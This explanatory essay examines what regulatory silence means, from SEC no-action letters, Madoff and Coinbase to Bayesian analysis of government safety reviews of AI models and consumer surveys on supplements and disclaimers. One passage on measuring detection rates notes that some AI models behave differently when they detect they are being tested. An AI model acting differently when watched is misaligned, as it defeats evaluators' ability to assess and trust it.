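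Two years later, a federal trial court in New York quoted the Second Circuit's language but still wrote that the letters were "entitled to deference". In *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (1998), the law professor Donna Nagy showed that such deference was common. Judges had variously called the letters law, orders, rulings, informal opinions and prosecutorial decisions. Many treated a staff letter as interchangeable with a formal interpretation by the full Commission and accepted it without analyzing the rule themselves. Nagy argued that nothing in legal doctrine justified this automatic deference.

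The Fifth Circuit went further in *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023). Staff at the CFTC, which regulates derivatives, had issued a no-action letter that let a political prediction market operate, and later withdrew it. The court treated the letter as a form of license, which officials could not withdraw without an adequate explanation.

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce has complained about the practice, as Law360 reported in *SEC's Peirce Says 'No-Action' Relief Has Become Secret Law*. The letters are published, but someone who read only the statutes and the SEC's formal rules would miss a good part of what securities lawyers treat as binding.

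### A no-objection letter based on the company's word

Shareholder proposals like the one at Cracker Barrel regularly led to no-action letters. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can have a proposal printed in the company's proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. The company may leave the proposal out on certain grounds, for instance if it deals with "ordinary business", but it must notify the SEC at least 80 days before filing the final proxy statement.

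The rule never required SEC staff to answer these notices, but for decades they did. Gerber and Gim (2026), two lawyers at Skadden, write in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* that companies, investors and proxy advisers (firms that recommend how big investors should vote) all accepted the outcome. A company with a no-action letter could leave out a proposal without damaging its reputation, even if investors would have liked to vote on it.

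On November 17, 2025, shortly after the shutdown, the staff announced that they would stop judging most of these disputes, citing the backlog of other filings and the large body of existing guidance (SEC, 2025). They made an exception for proposals that might be improper under state law.

A company could still get a letter by including "an unqualified representation" that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. The staff would then reply that, "based solely on" this representation, they would not object. They would not evaluate the representation or express a view on the company's reasons.

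The FDA's no-questions letter at least follows a review by scientists, while the new SEC letter confirmed only that the company had vouched for itself. Companies still wanted a letter from the SEC, and the sentence required to get one took almost no effort to write. Gerber and Gim found that about 95 percent of the notices in the 2026 season contained that sentence and received a no-objection letter.

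The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) asked the agency to reverse the change. In March 2026 two shareholder groups, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and As You Sow, sued the SEC. According to Ballotpedia (2026), they complained, among other things, that staff had sent no-objection letters before shareholders could respond, as in a January case involving the company Royal Gold. The suit was still pending in late July.

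### What companies, investors and courts did in 2026

Some investors expected companies to throw out most proposals once nobody at the SEC could refuse. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) published figures that show something less dramatic:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 |
| Share that companies challenged | 39% | 30% |
| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 |
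| Share excluded | 22% | 24% |

Companies challenged fewer proposals in 2026 than in 2025, but on these figures the share of challenges that ended in exclusion rose from about 57 percent to about 80 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if companies became choosier and the staff stopped rejecting their challenges.

Other counts differ. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) found that exclusion notices fell by 48.5 percent, and concluded that companies were reluctant to act without the SEC's backing. The drop probably overstates the effect of the new policy, because the 2026 count leaves out notices filed before the November announcement and one shareholder whose proposals drew 44 notices in 2025 submitted none in 2026. Reuters figures cited in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) show a smaller shift in the same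 direction, with companies having included 66 percent of known proposals by mid-June, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

More of the disputes went to court. Shareholders filed six lawsuits over excluded proposals in 2026. They had filed fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). Three of the cases settled. AT&T and PepsiCo agreed to hold the votes, and Axon agreed to disclose its political spending.

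Judges ruled in the other three. Cleary Gottlieb's *Rule 14a-8 Litigation Update* (2026) reports that two courts refused to order companies to include proposals and one granted the order. New York State's pension fund won that order against BJ's Wholesale Club, which had excluded a deforestation proposal even though the SEC staff no longer judged such exclusions. None of the three rulings finally decided whether the company could exclude the proposal. Jones Day explains that courts had rarely needed to interpret Rule 14a-8 before, because both sides generally deferred to the staff.

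Companies seem to have considered which shareholders could afford to sue. About 45 percent of the excluded proposals came from one individual, John Chevedden. Glass Lewis found that the share of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half. Trillium, an investment firm, got BJ's to restore a proposal on greenhouse gases by threatening to bring several proposals of its own outside Rule 14a-8.

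Investors did little to punish the companies in director elections. Most of the directors who chaired the relevant board committees received more than 90 percent of the vote. The proxy adviser ISS recommended voting against one of them because the company had not clearly explained an exclusion, then reversed its recommendation when the company did so. A clear explanation seems to have mattered more to ISS than the staff's no-objection letter.

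The staff stopped sending even these letters on August 14, 2026. They said in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) that they would no longer answer the notices, though companies must keep filing them. They had received no requests under the state-law exception. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the retreat as "from no-action, to no-objection, to no response". In September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and company documents.

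### Investors who trusted the SEC's examinations of Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while reporting trades that never took place. The fraud collapsed when he confessed in December 2008. The next year, the SEC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published a long account, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*.

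The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. According to the Inspector General, none was thorough or competent. A single check with an outside party could have exposed the scheme, but in one examination staff drafted a letter asking an outside body for data on Madoff's trades, then did not send it because reviewing the data would have taken too long. In another, examiners asked about trading during a particular period at a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use. The institution replied that there had been none in the account, and the examiners did not follow up.

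Madoff told hesitant investors about the examinations, and the Inspector General concluded that the examinations had encouraged more people to invest. Investors were understandably reassured, because they knew that federal examiners had visited and that Madoff was still in business, but not that the examiners had never confirmed the trades with anyone else.

The ban on claiming approval offered these investors little protection. Under Section 26, an examination is not a finding, and claiming that the SEC had approved Madoff's trading would have been illegal. But Madoff could truthfully say that the SEC had examined his firm and let listeners draw their own conclusion. Some victims later sued the government over the SEC's failures, but they lost because the law generally protects officials' choices about how to investigate.

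### What Coinbase made of its registration statement

Coinbase, the largest American platform for trading crypto-assets, based a more sophisticated argument on the SEC's inaction. Its parent company filed a registration statement in February 2021, the SEC declared it effective, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq that April. In June 2023 the SEC sued, alleging that Coinbase was running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency because some of the assets on its platform were sold as securities.

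Coinbase argued in court and in public that the SEC's suit had no legal support, partly because the agency had declared the company's registration statement effective in 2021, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Coinbase Court Embraces 'Ecosystem' Approach to Identifying Crypto-Asset Securities*. The statement described the business at length. It seemed strange for an agency set up to protect investors to read that description, let the public buy the shares, and then claim two years later that the core of the business was illegal.

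The argument has some force. Under Section 23, the fact that a registration statement is effective does not mean that the SEC has found it accurate or approved the shares, but the section does not mention whether the company's business is lawful. Judge Katherine Polk Failla seemed to see the point at an early hearing, where she said she would have expected the SEC to look into what Coinbase was doing. Still, if letting a statement take effect is not a finding about the shares, it would be odd to treat it as a finding about everything the company did. SEC staff review a registration statement mainly for its disclosures, and Coinbase had disclosed the risk that regulators might treat assets on its platform as securities.

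The timing also weakens the argument. Coinbase's platform offered about 55 crypto-assets in April 2021 and about 254 by March 2023. The Solana token SOL, one of the two that the judge examined most closely, became available there around June 2021. Coinbase had already gone public by then, so nobody reviewing its registration statement could have accepted the SOL listing.

The ruling on March 27, 2024, went mostly against Coinbase but did not settle what an effective registration statement implies. Failla (2024), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*, mentioned the registration only as background. The judge rejected the broader claim that the SEC had not given Coinbase fair notice. The agency had published warnings about crypto-assets in 2017 and 2019. Coinbase had published its own guide to the relevant legal test in 2016 and screened assets against it, so it could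 "hardly claim to have lacked notice" that the law might apply. In a footnote, Failla called Coinbase's efforts to discuss the law with the SEC commendable but held that they did not prevent the agency from suing.

The decision let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase continue but did not establish that Coinbase had broken the law. In February 2025, under new leadership, the SEC agreed to dismiss the case. It said it was doing so to reform its approach to crypto, not because of the merits of its claims. Coinbase could truthfully say that the SEC had dropped the case, but not that the SEC had found its business lawful.

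## How much information a reviewer's silence carries

Federal securities law settles what the SEC's inaction means in court. But an investor still has to judge whether a company that officials examined without objecting is any more likely to be sound than one they never examined. The same question of probability arises when a government tests an AI model and raises no objection.

### When "no evidence of harm" is good evidence

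Since John Locke, philosophers have treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. The standard example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare this with an argument many scientists would accept, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that textbook examples of this argument are weak rather than unsound. Its strength depends largely on whether someone would have found the evidence if it existed. The lack of proof against ghosts is poor evidence that they exist, because nobody has a good test for them. Drug trials can detect many side effects, so a trial that finds none is some evidence that the drug is safe.

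A reviewer's silence is also evidence only if the reviewer looked. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If you look for bear tracks and find none, that is evidence that no bear has visited. It is no evidence if you never looked, or if a friend staying with you always covers the tracks. A food company does something somewhat similar when it has the FDA stop evaluating its notice before a refusal.

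Hahn and Oaksford also use the idea of "epistemic closure", meaning the extent to which a record includes all the relevant facts. Suppose the organizer of an office picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. You can infer that he is probably coming if everyone else has replied, but not if nobody has. Similarly, it is hard to interpret an agency's list of objections without knowing how many files its reviewers have finished.

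People seem to reason about this fairly sensibly when they have the facts. In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. Whether the argument was for or against the claim mattered much less (4.53 versus 4.27).

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 people about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax policy had made the country richer. Participants took the silence as a sign that it had not, and more so when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance. An expert's silence is stronger evidence because ignorance is less likely to explain it. But the politician's silence was also easier to interpret because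 the politician obviously wanted to say yes. Reviewers may stay silent because they found nothing, ran out of time or didn't want a fight with the developer, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

### The formula

Three numbers determine how much information a reviewer's silence carries. The prior odds are the chance that the model is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe, as judged before the review. The detection rate is the chance that the reviewer objects if the model is unsafe, and the false-objection rate is the chance that the reviewer objects if it is safe.

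An unsafe model gets through in silence with a probability of one minus the detection rate. For a safe model, the probability is one minus the false-objection rate. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two:

Odds of "unsafe" after silence = prior odds × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-objection rate)

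Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, and reviewers object to 60 percent of the unsafe models and 5 percent of the safe ones. The reviewers then stay silent about 40 unsafe models and 855 safe ones. A model they stay silent about has a 40 in 895 chance of being unsafe, or about 4.5 percent, down from 10 percent before the review.

An objection from the same reviewers would be far stronger evidence than their silence. They object to 60 unsafe models and 45 safe ones, so an objection raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 10 percent to about 57 percent. This difference is common with tests that raise few false alarms but miss many real problems.

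If a reviewer's detection rate equals their false-objection rate, their silence carries no information. This is true of a reviewer who never objects and of one who objects at random.

The result also depends on the prior chance that the model is unsafe. If that chance were 1 percent, the same silence would lower it to 0.4 percent, but if it were 50 percent, it would still be about 30 percent after the silence.

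### Narrow tests and unread files

Suppose the tests cover only a third of the ways a model could be unsafe, as might happen with a benchmark limited to cyber capabilities. The reviewers still catch 60 percent of the dangers they test for, but their overall detection rate falls to 20 percent. If they instead run the full tests on only half the models, both rates fall by half.

| Review | Detection rate | False-objection rate | Chance unsafe after silence |
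|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full tests on every model | 60% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Full tests on half the models | 30% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Tests covering a third of the dangers | 20% | 5% | 8.6% |
| Those narrow tests on half the models | 10% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| No model examined | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The 7.4 percent applies to someone who doesn't know which half of the models the reviewers examined. Someone who did know would estimate 4.5 percent for the examined models and 10 percent for the others.

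The 8.6 percent for narrow tests is also an average. Suppose each unsafe model is dangerous in only one way, and a third of them are dangerous because of their cyber abilities. Silence then lowers the chance of a cyber danger from 3.3 percent to about 1.4 percent. The chance of any other danger rises slightly, from 6.7 percent to about 7.1 percent, because the objections have removed other models from the pool. Silence from a cyber review can therefore be good evidence about cyber risk without giving any reassurance about biological weapons.

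*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC Inspector General's account to the Senate, describes two SEC examinations of Madoff, in 2004 and 2005, that focused too narrowly on front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). Even a thorough search that found no front-running would have been weak evidence that Madoff was trading at all.

### What a clean AI test is worth

Detection rates for AI models depend heavily on how often the failure occurs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same formula to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. One hypothetical test has 520 prompts, as many as the widely used public set AdvBench, and its testers object if even one answer is harmful.

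In a test of 520 prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5 percent chance of a clean result, so the test almost always catches it. At one in 1,000, the chance of a clean result is 59 percent, and at one in 10,000 it is 95 percent. After 520 clean answers, the testers can say that the rate of harmful answers to such prompts is probably below one in 174. A product that answers millions of questions a day could still do a lot of harm at a rate below that.

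These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Many test sets are built from a few templates, so 520 prompts may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

A better test can be more informative than a longer one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team provokes harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If that team failed to provoke harm, the 10 percent chance that the model in the running example is unsafe would fall to about 1.2 percent. But if the team could also provoke harm from 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would lower the chance only to about 6.9 percent. To interpret a failed attempt, a reader therefore needs the team's success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

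Silence from a capable reviewer who examined the whole model is evidence that the model is safe, and in the first row of the table it more than halves the risk. A record of objecting helps to show that a reviewer is capable, particularly if later evidence supported the objections. Frances Kelsey's office objected to thalidomide repeatedly before anyone there knew about the birth defects. A drug that the three reviewers there had read about without sending a letter of objection would have deserved somewhat more trust than one nobody had reviewed.

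If two reviewers with the rates in the first row worked independently and both stayed silent, the chance of a problem would fall to about 1.9 percent. The second reviewer's silence would barely lower the chance if that reviewer just repeated the first one's tests.

The detection rate can also be measured directly by giving reviewers a model known to have the dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The measured rate could still be too high, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

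### When buyers stop checking

A buyer, such as a hospital, might test models before using them. Suppose its test catches half of the unsafe models and never rejects a safe one. Without government review, 50 of the 100 unsafe models and all 900 safe ones pass the test, so a model that passes has about a 5.3 percent chance of being unsafe.

Then the government introduces the narrow review. If the hospital keeps its own check, a model that passes both has about a 4.5 percent chance of being unsafe, assuming that the two don't tend to miss the same models. If the hospital hears that the government raised no objection and drops its check, the chance is 8.6 percent. The hospital is then less safe than it was before the review, even though the review catches some unsafe models.

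In general, a review makes buyers less safe when its silence lowers the odds by less than the buyers' reduced checking raises them. For a buyer who drops a check entirely, this happens when

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-objection rate) for the review is greater than the same ratio for the buyer's check.

The ratio is 0.84 for the narrow review and 0.5 for the hospital's check. The review would have to catch at least 52.5 percent of unsafe models to replace the check without adding risk. The full review catches 60 percent, so a hospital that relied on it alone would be slightly safer than before. If the hospital kept its own check alongside the narrow review, the check's detection rate could fall from 50 percent to about 41 percent before the hospital was worse protected than with its original check alone.

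A buyer that drops its own check saves money, so it is worse off overall only if the added expected harm exceeds the saving. A hospital that relies on the narrow review alone faces a risk of 8.6 percent, about 3.3 percentage points more than the 5.3 percent it faced with only its own check. If an unsafe model would cost the hospital $1 million, the added risk raises its expected loss by roughly $33,000, so a hospital that saves $50,000 by dropping its check still comes out ahead.

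Hearing about a review could never harm a buyer who understood all this, because the buyer could always ignore it. The danger is mainly to someone who mistakes the 8.6 percent for 4.5 percent and drops a check that was worth keeping.

Economists call the loss of private checking the "crowding-out effect" (*Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, 2022). They disagree more about when it does harm than about whether it happens. In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, Ui (2022) uses a mathematical model to show that more public information can leave people more uncertain when each gains by acting as the others do. But if people were gathering a lot of information themselves, what they save by gathering less makes them better off.

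Even buyers who understand the review may stop relying on their own information sooner when a public signal arrives, if they can also watch what others choose. Later buyers then learn less from those choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes how this can make decisions less accurate on average, although a sufficiently accurate signal still improves them.

The Madoff case shows the harm a dropped check can do. Kotz found that many private firms, with no legal power to demand records, had looked into Madoff and decided that investing with him was unwise. Several doubted that he could be trading options in such volumes when no trading partners were visible. Their basic checks worked better than the SEC's examinations, which had reassured other investors.

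Product safety offers a loose parallel. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* found no downward shift in poisonings from the covered products after safety caps were introduced, and attributed this partly to parents who left the caps off. It called this a "lulling effect". Child-resistant lighters worked much better. *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations* (Viscusi and Dalafave, 2022) estimated that the lighter rule cut injuries to children under five by 71 percent. A partial safeguard can therefore do a lot of good if the protection it adds outweighs the harm from people taking less care.

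Certification experiments are closer to a reviewer's situation. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), groups of two sellers and two buyers traded with and without certification. Accurate certification raised a group's profits before certification fees were deducted, but not after. Error-prone certification did not raise profits before fees and lowered them after fees. The game was small and artificial, but it suggests that unreliable certification can leave a market worse off than no certification.

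### What an outsider would have to know

To put numbers into the formula, an outsider would first need to know what the tests covered, since a reviewer can't object to a danger they didn't look for. The reviewer's access to the model matters almost as much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read answers. They rarely if ever see the model's internals, training data or written reasoning.

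How much a review can cover depends on both the time available and the number of testers, since two testers can't check as much in thirty days as forty can. *Frontier AI Auditing* says outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a short window lets evaluators use basic methods to find obvious weaknesses, while a longer one lets them design, debug and adapt their tests.

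A fixed number of days is also an odd way to decide when to stop testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose using the test results instead. Testers run the system on tasks like those it will be used for and record each new kind of failure. After every run, they calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen, and they stop when that limit is low enough. The guarantee holds even if they check the limit after every run, but it depends on their recognizing failures and knowing how the test tasks differ from real ones.

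The threshold for objecting affects how often reviewers raise false alarms and how often they stay silent about real problems. Reviewers who speak up only about catastrophic dangers will raise few false alarms, but they will not mention many lesser problems.

Finally, an outsider would need to know what happened to withdrawn filings and private objections. Suppose the reviewers in the first row keep half of their objections private, and the developers release those models unchanged. The chance that a model with no public objection is unsafe is then 7.4 percent, the same as if the reviewers had read only half the files. If the developers fixed the problems before release, the figure would be lower.

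Even a complete account of a review would leave some uncertainty about how often it catches problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testing before release cannot anticipate every kind of failure, and describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

Very little of this information is public for the American reviews. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the administration finished designing its voluntary tests in August 2026, an official did not immediately give details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Developers' own reports don't make up for this. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both the harmful outputs and the tests.

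## What consumers and investors infer when no objection or warning appears

A buyer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a reviewer's silence should reassure them. Pollsters and psychologists have measured how much it reassures people in practice, though mostly for products unrelated to AI. Dietary supplements are the best-studied case.

### What Americans believe about supplements

*About 8 in 10 Americans take supplements* (Kikuchi and Kennedy, 2026) reports that 78 percent of US adults take at least one supplement, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 people. The FDA does not approve these products before sale, and it does not have to respond when a seller notifies it of a new ingredient.

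Several surveys have asked whether people know that dietary supplements are sold without premarket approval. Consumer Reports' *Supplements* (2022) covers a nationally representative sample of 3,070 adults. The Healing Works Foundation, a health nonprofit, published results in 2021 from an online survey of more than 2,000 people. Citeline's *Amway Survey Shows US Consumers Commonly Believe Supplements Have Premarket Approval* reports a 2024 Ipsos poll of 1,000 people for Amway, which sells supplements. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* quotes an older survey of 3,500 adults, the largest in a 2015 review by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues. *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use*, a review of research on American service members, cites another survey.

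| Source | Mistaken belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|---:|
| Consumer Reports | The FDA has tested supplements for safety | 34% of adults |
| Consumer Reports | Makers need FDA approval before selling | 22% of adults |
| Healing Works Foundation | The FDA has declared most supplements safe and effective | 52% of users |
| Citeline | The FDA approves supplements before sale | 47% of respondents |
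| Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter | Weight-loss and herbal products need approval for effectiveness | 48.8% of users, 45% of others |
| *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use* | The law requires proof that supplements are safe | 38% of users in the military |

The shares differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Consumer Reports asked people to judge the statement that makers "do not have to get the FDA's approval", so people who tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out were more likely to answer correctly. In the survey of 3,500 adults, agreeing was the wrong answer. Consumer Reports also let people answer "don't know", and about a quarter did. The share of Americans who would say unprompted that the government approves supplements is probably closer to Consumer Reports' 22 percent than to the 47 percent in Amway's poll.

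In the Consumer Reports figures, 34 percent of adults thought the FDA had tested supplements for safety, but only 22 percent thought it had to approve them, so at least one adult in ten believed the first but not the second. These people seem to have assumed that someone in the government had checked the supplements, even though they didn't think the law required approval.

Some consumers also believe that a product must be safe if nobody has removed it from sale. Sleep Review reported that 32 percent of supplement takers in the 2021 survey thought a supplement that could be dangerous would not be allowed on sale. This is partly true, but the FDA usually has to learn about the danger first, often from people who have already taken the product.

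None of these surveys can show that the FDA's silence caused the beliefs. People may simply trust a label or advertisement without thinking about a regulator. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed 2,164 adults a label for an invented supplement called Viadin H. Roughly 40 percent thought the product would probably lower the risk of a heart attack when the label mentioned the heart, compared with roughly 20 percent when it mentioned the brain. In a Polish study of 397 adults, *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, 45.7 percent thought that at least one of three advertisements implied proof from trials in people.

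### What people think approval means

People also read too much into actual approvals. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin reported a national randomized trial of 2,944 adults in *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011). Thirty-nine percent of participants believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 percent believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

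Neither is true, since many approved drugs help only modestly or can do serious damage.

A shopper who wrongly thinks the FDA approved a supplement may also misunderstand what approval would have meant. Nobody seems to have asked the same people about both, so it is unclear how often one person makes both mistakes. But a company that corrected only the first mistake, by explaining that its product was "reviewed, not approved", would leave its customers with an inflated idea of what a government reviewer looks for.

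### Unmarked headlines

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether people draw conclusions from a missing objection. They recruited 5,271 Americans online and showed each of them 12 true and 12 false news headlines formatted as Facebook posts. One group saw six of the false headlines tagged as disputed by fact-checkers, while the control group saw no tags.

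On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the tagged headlines 0.187 for accuracy, slightly below the 0.220 that the control group gave false headlines. False headlines without a tag rose to 0.229, and true headlines, none of which had a tag, rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Pennycook and colleagues call this rise for untagged headlines the implied truth effect. It was roughly one point on a scale of 100, about a third as large as the effect of the warning itself.

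Some participants also explained how they understood an untagged headline. The correct answer was that nobody had checked it yet, but 21.5 percent thought that fact-checkers had examined it and found it true, and another 28.3 percent gave a different wrong answer.

A second study used a more prominent warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all of whom sometimes shared political content on social media, said which headlines they would consider sharing. Those in the group shown warnings would consider sharing 36.2 percent of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8 percent in the control group. For true headlines, the figures were 44.5 and 40.9 percent.

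Participants had reason to trust unstamped headlines more. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones were stamped. That left 16 true and 4 false headlines without a stamp, so the chance that an unstamped headline was false fell from 50 percent to 20 percent. In the terms of the earlier formula, the fact-checkers had a detection rate of 75 percent and raised no false objections. Pennycook and colleagues make a similar point with a formal model in which anyone who follows Bayes' rule trusts unmarked headlines more. If anything, the participants reacted weakly, although willingness to share a headline is not the same as belief in it. The four false headlines without a stamp benefited along with the true ones.

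A third group also saw the word "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. That left four true and four false headlines unstamped, so a missing stamp no longer indicated whether a headline was true. The implied truth effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines. This is evidence that people can interpret silence correctly once they know which items someone has checked.

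However, Katherine Clayton and colleagues tested similar tags on about 3,000 people in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* and found no change in how accurate people thought the unlabeled headlines were. A sample of that size could easily miss an effect of one point in a hundred, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Together, they suggest that a subtle warning on some items does little to change how people see the rest.

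When a regulator publicly objects to some products, buyers are in much the same position as the headline readers. The FDA posts warning letters about supplements, and a shopper who knew this might well conclude that a brand without a letter had passed. But the headline readers saw the warnings and the unmarked items within minutes of each other, while most shoppers never see a warning letter. The American government also has no duty to publish its objections to an AI model. If people take comfort from its silence, they more likely do so because they heard that testing took place than because they saw other models fail.

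### When the seller stays silent

The headline experiments used a third-party checker with nothing to sell, whereas Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied silence from someone with a stake in the answer. In their game, a "sender" learns a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a "receiver" or withhold it, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high.

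In theory, a sender gains nothing by withholding a number. A sender with a 5 should show it. Receivers can then assume that a silent sender has at most a 4, so a sender with a 4 should show it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2. Only a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so a receiver who sees no number should guess 1.

In practice, senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Senders' expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback.

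The receivers in the game could be suspicious of silence and still not suspicious enough, so this result need not contradict the finding by Young and colleagues that people treat a politician's silence as a bad sign. Their study had no secret number, so nobody could say whether people's suspicion of the politician was too strong or too weak.

The sender in this game resembles a company more than a regulator. A food company that asks the FDA to stop evaluating its notice is like a sender withholding a number it expects to be low. A software firm does something similar if it advertises that a government body tested its product but omits the results. Agency staff usually have less to gain from a buyer's good opinion, so their silence is less suspicious.

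Buyers outside the laboratory have a harder task than the receivers did. A receiver knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to show it, but a shopper often doesn't know that a review took place or that a company ended it early. Buyers also get much less feedback. If a supplement's harm is rare or takes years to appear, someone who trusts it too much may never discover the mistake.

### Whether disclaimers help

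The obvious remedy is to tell people that no one has approved the product. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 requires something similar of American supplement makers. If a label describes what the product does for the body, it must also say that the FDA has not evaluated "this statement" and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease.

That wording is not ideal because it covers only the claim. A careful reader could conclude that the FDA had examined the pills but not the claim.

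In a 2007 experiment published in *Health Psychology*, Tonya Dodge and Annette Kaufman found that the disclaimer did not measurably change how safe or effective people thought a supplement was. People who were told directly that the FDA had not approved the product thought it less safe, but no less effective. Even that result is uncertain, because in a later experiment with a supplement for the immune system, information about FDA approval had no statistically significant effect on beliefs about safety or effectiveness.

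The 2015 review by Kesselheim and colleagues, which covers 11 studies, is no more encouraging. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, people mostly failed to notice the disclaimer or said that it made no difference to them, and many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it had not. The trade publication MM+M reports that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". That reaction is understandable, since the disclaimer appears on nearly every bottle, whether or not anything is wrong with the contents.

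In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Green and Armstrong (2012) found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers in advertising benefit consumers, and they argue that telling people to avoid something often has the opposite effect. The supplement studies support the first claim better than the second, because the disclaimer mostly had no effect in those studies.

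The FDA has sensibly tested wording of this kind by checking whether people who see a health claim with a qualification rate the evidence as weaker than people who see the claim alone. Assadourian and colleagues ran a similar test on fish oil with 2,239 adults. One label carried an FDA-permitted claim that the oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" and, in smaller type on the back, the required caution that the research is not conclusive. Of the people who saw this label, 60.3 percent thought the oil would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9 percent of those who saw no health claim. The caution may still have reduced people's confidence in the claim, but the study can't show this because no group saw the claim without it.

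Printing a disclaimer in bigger type may not correct the impression an advertisement leaves. The FTC, which polices American advertising, tested a booklet of 18 testimonials for a supplement. Some versions had a boxed disclaimer in 14-point type at the bottom of every page. Drawing on its research, the agency warned in its 2009 guidance on endorsements that even prominently telling consumers that most people would not get similar results did not adequately correct the impression left by testimonials.

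### Wording that worked better

The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study* summarizes an earlier FTC study, which found that "strong" disclaimers can significantly change how much scientific proof people think a health claim has.

Schwartz and Woloshin got larger effects from short explanations. They asked people to choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown only to lower cholesterol and one shown to prevent heart attacks. Without any explanation, 59 percent chose the second drug, compared with 71 percent of those who first read that lower cholesterol does not always mean fewer heart attacks. They also asked people to choose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. Explaining that it takes time to learn how safe a new drug is increased the share choosing the older one from 34 to 53 percent. Adding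 direct advice on what to ask for made no further difference in either case.

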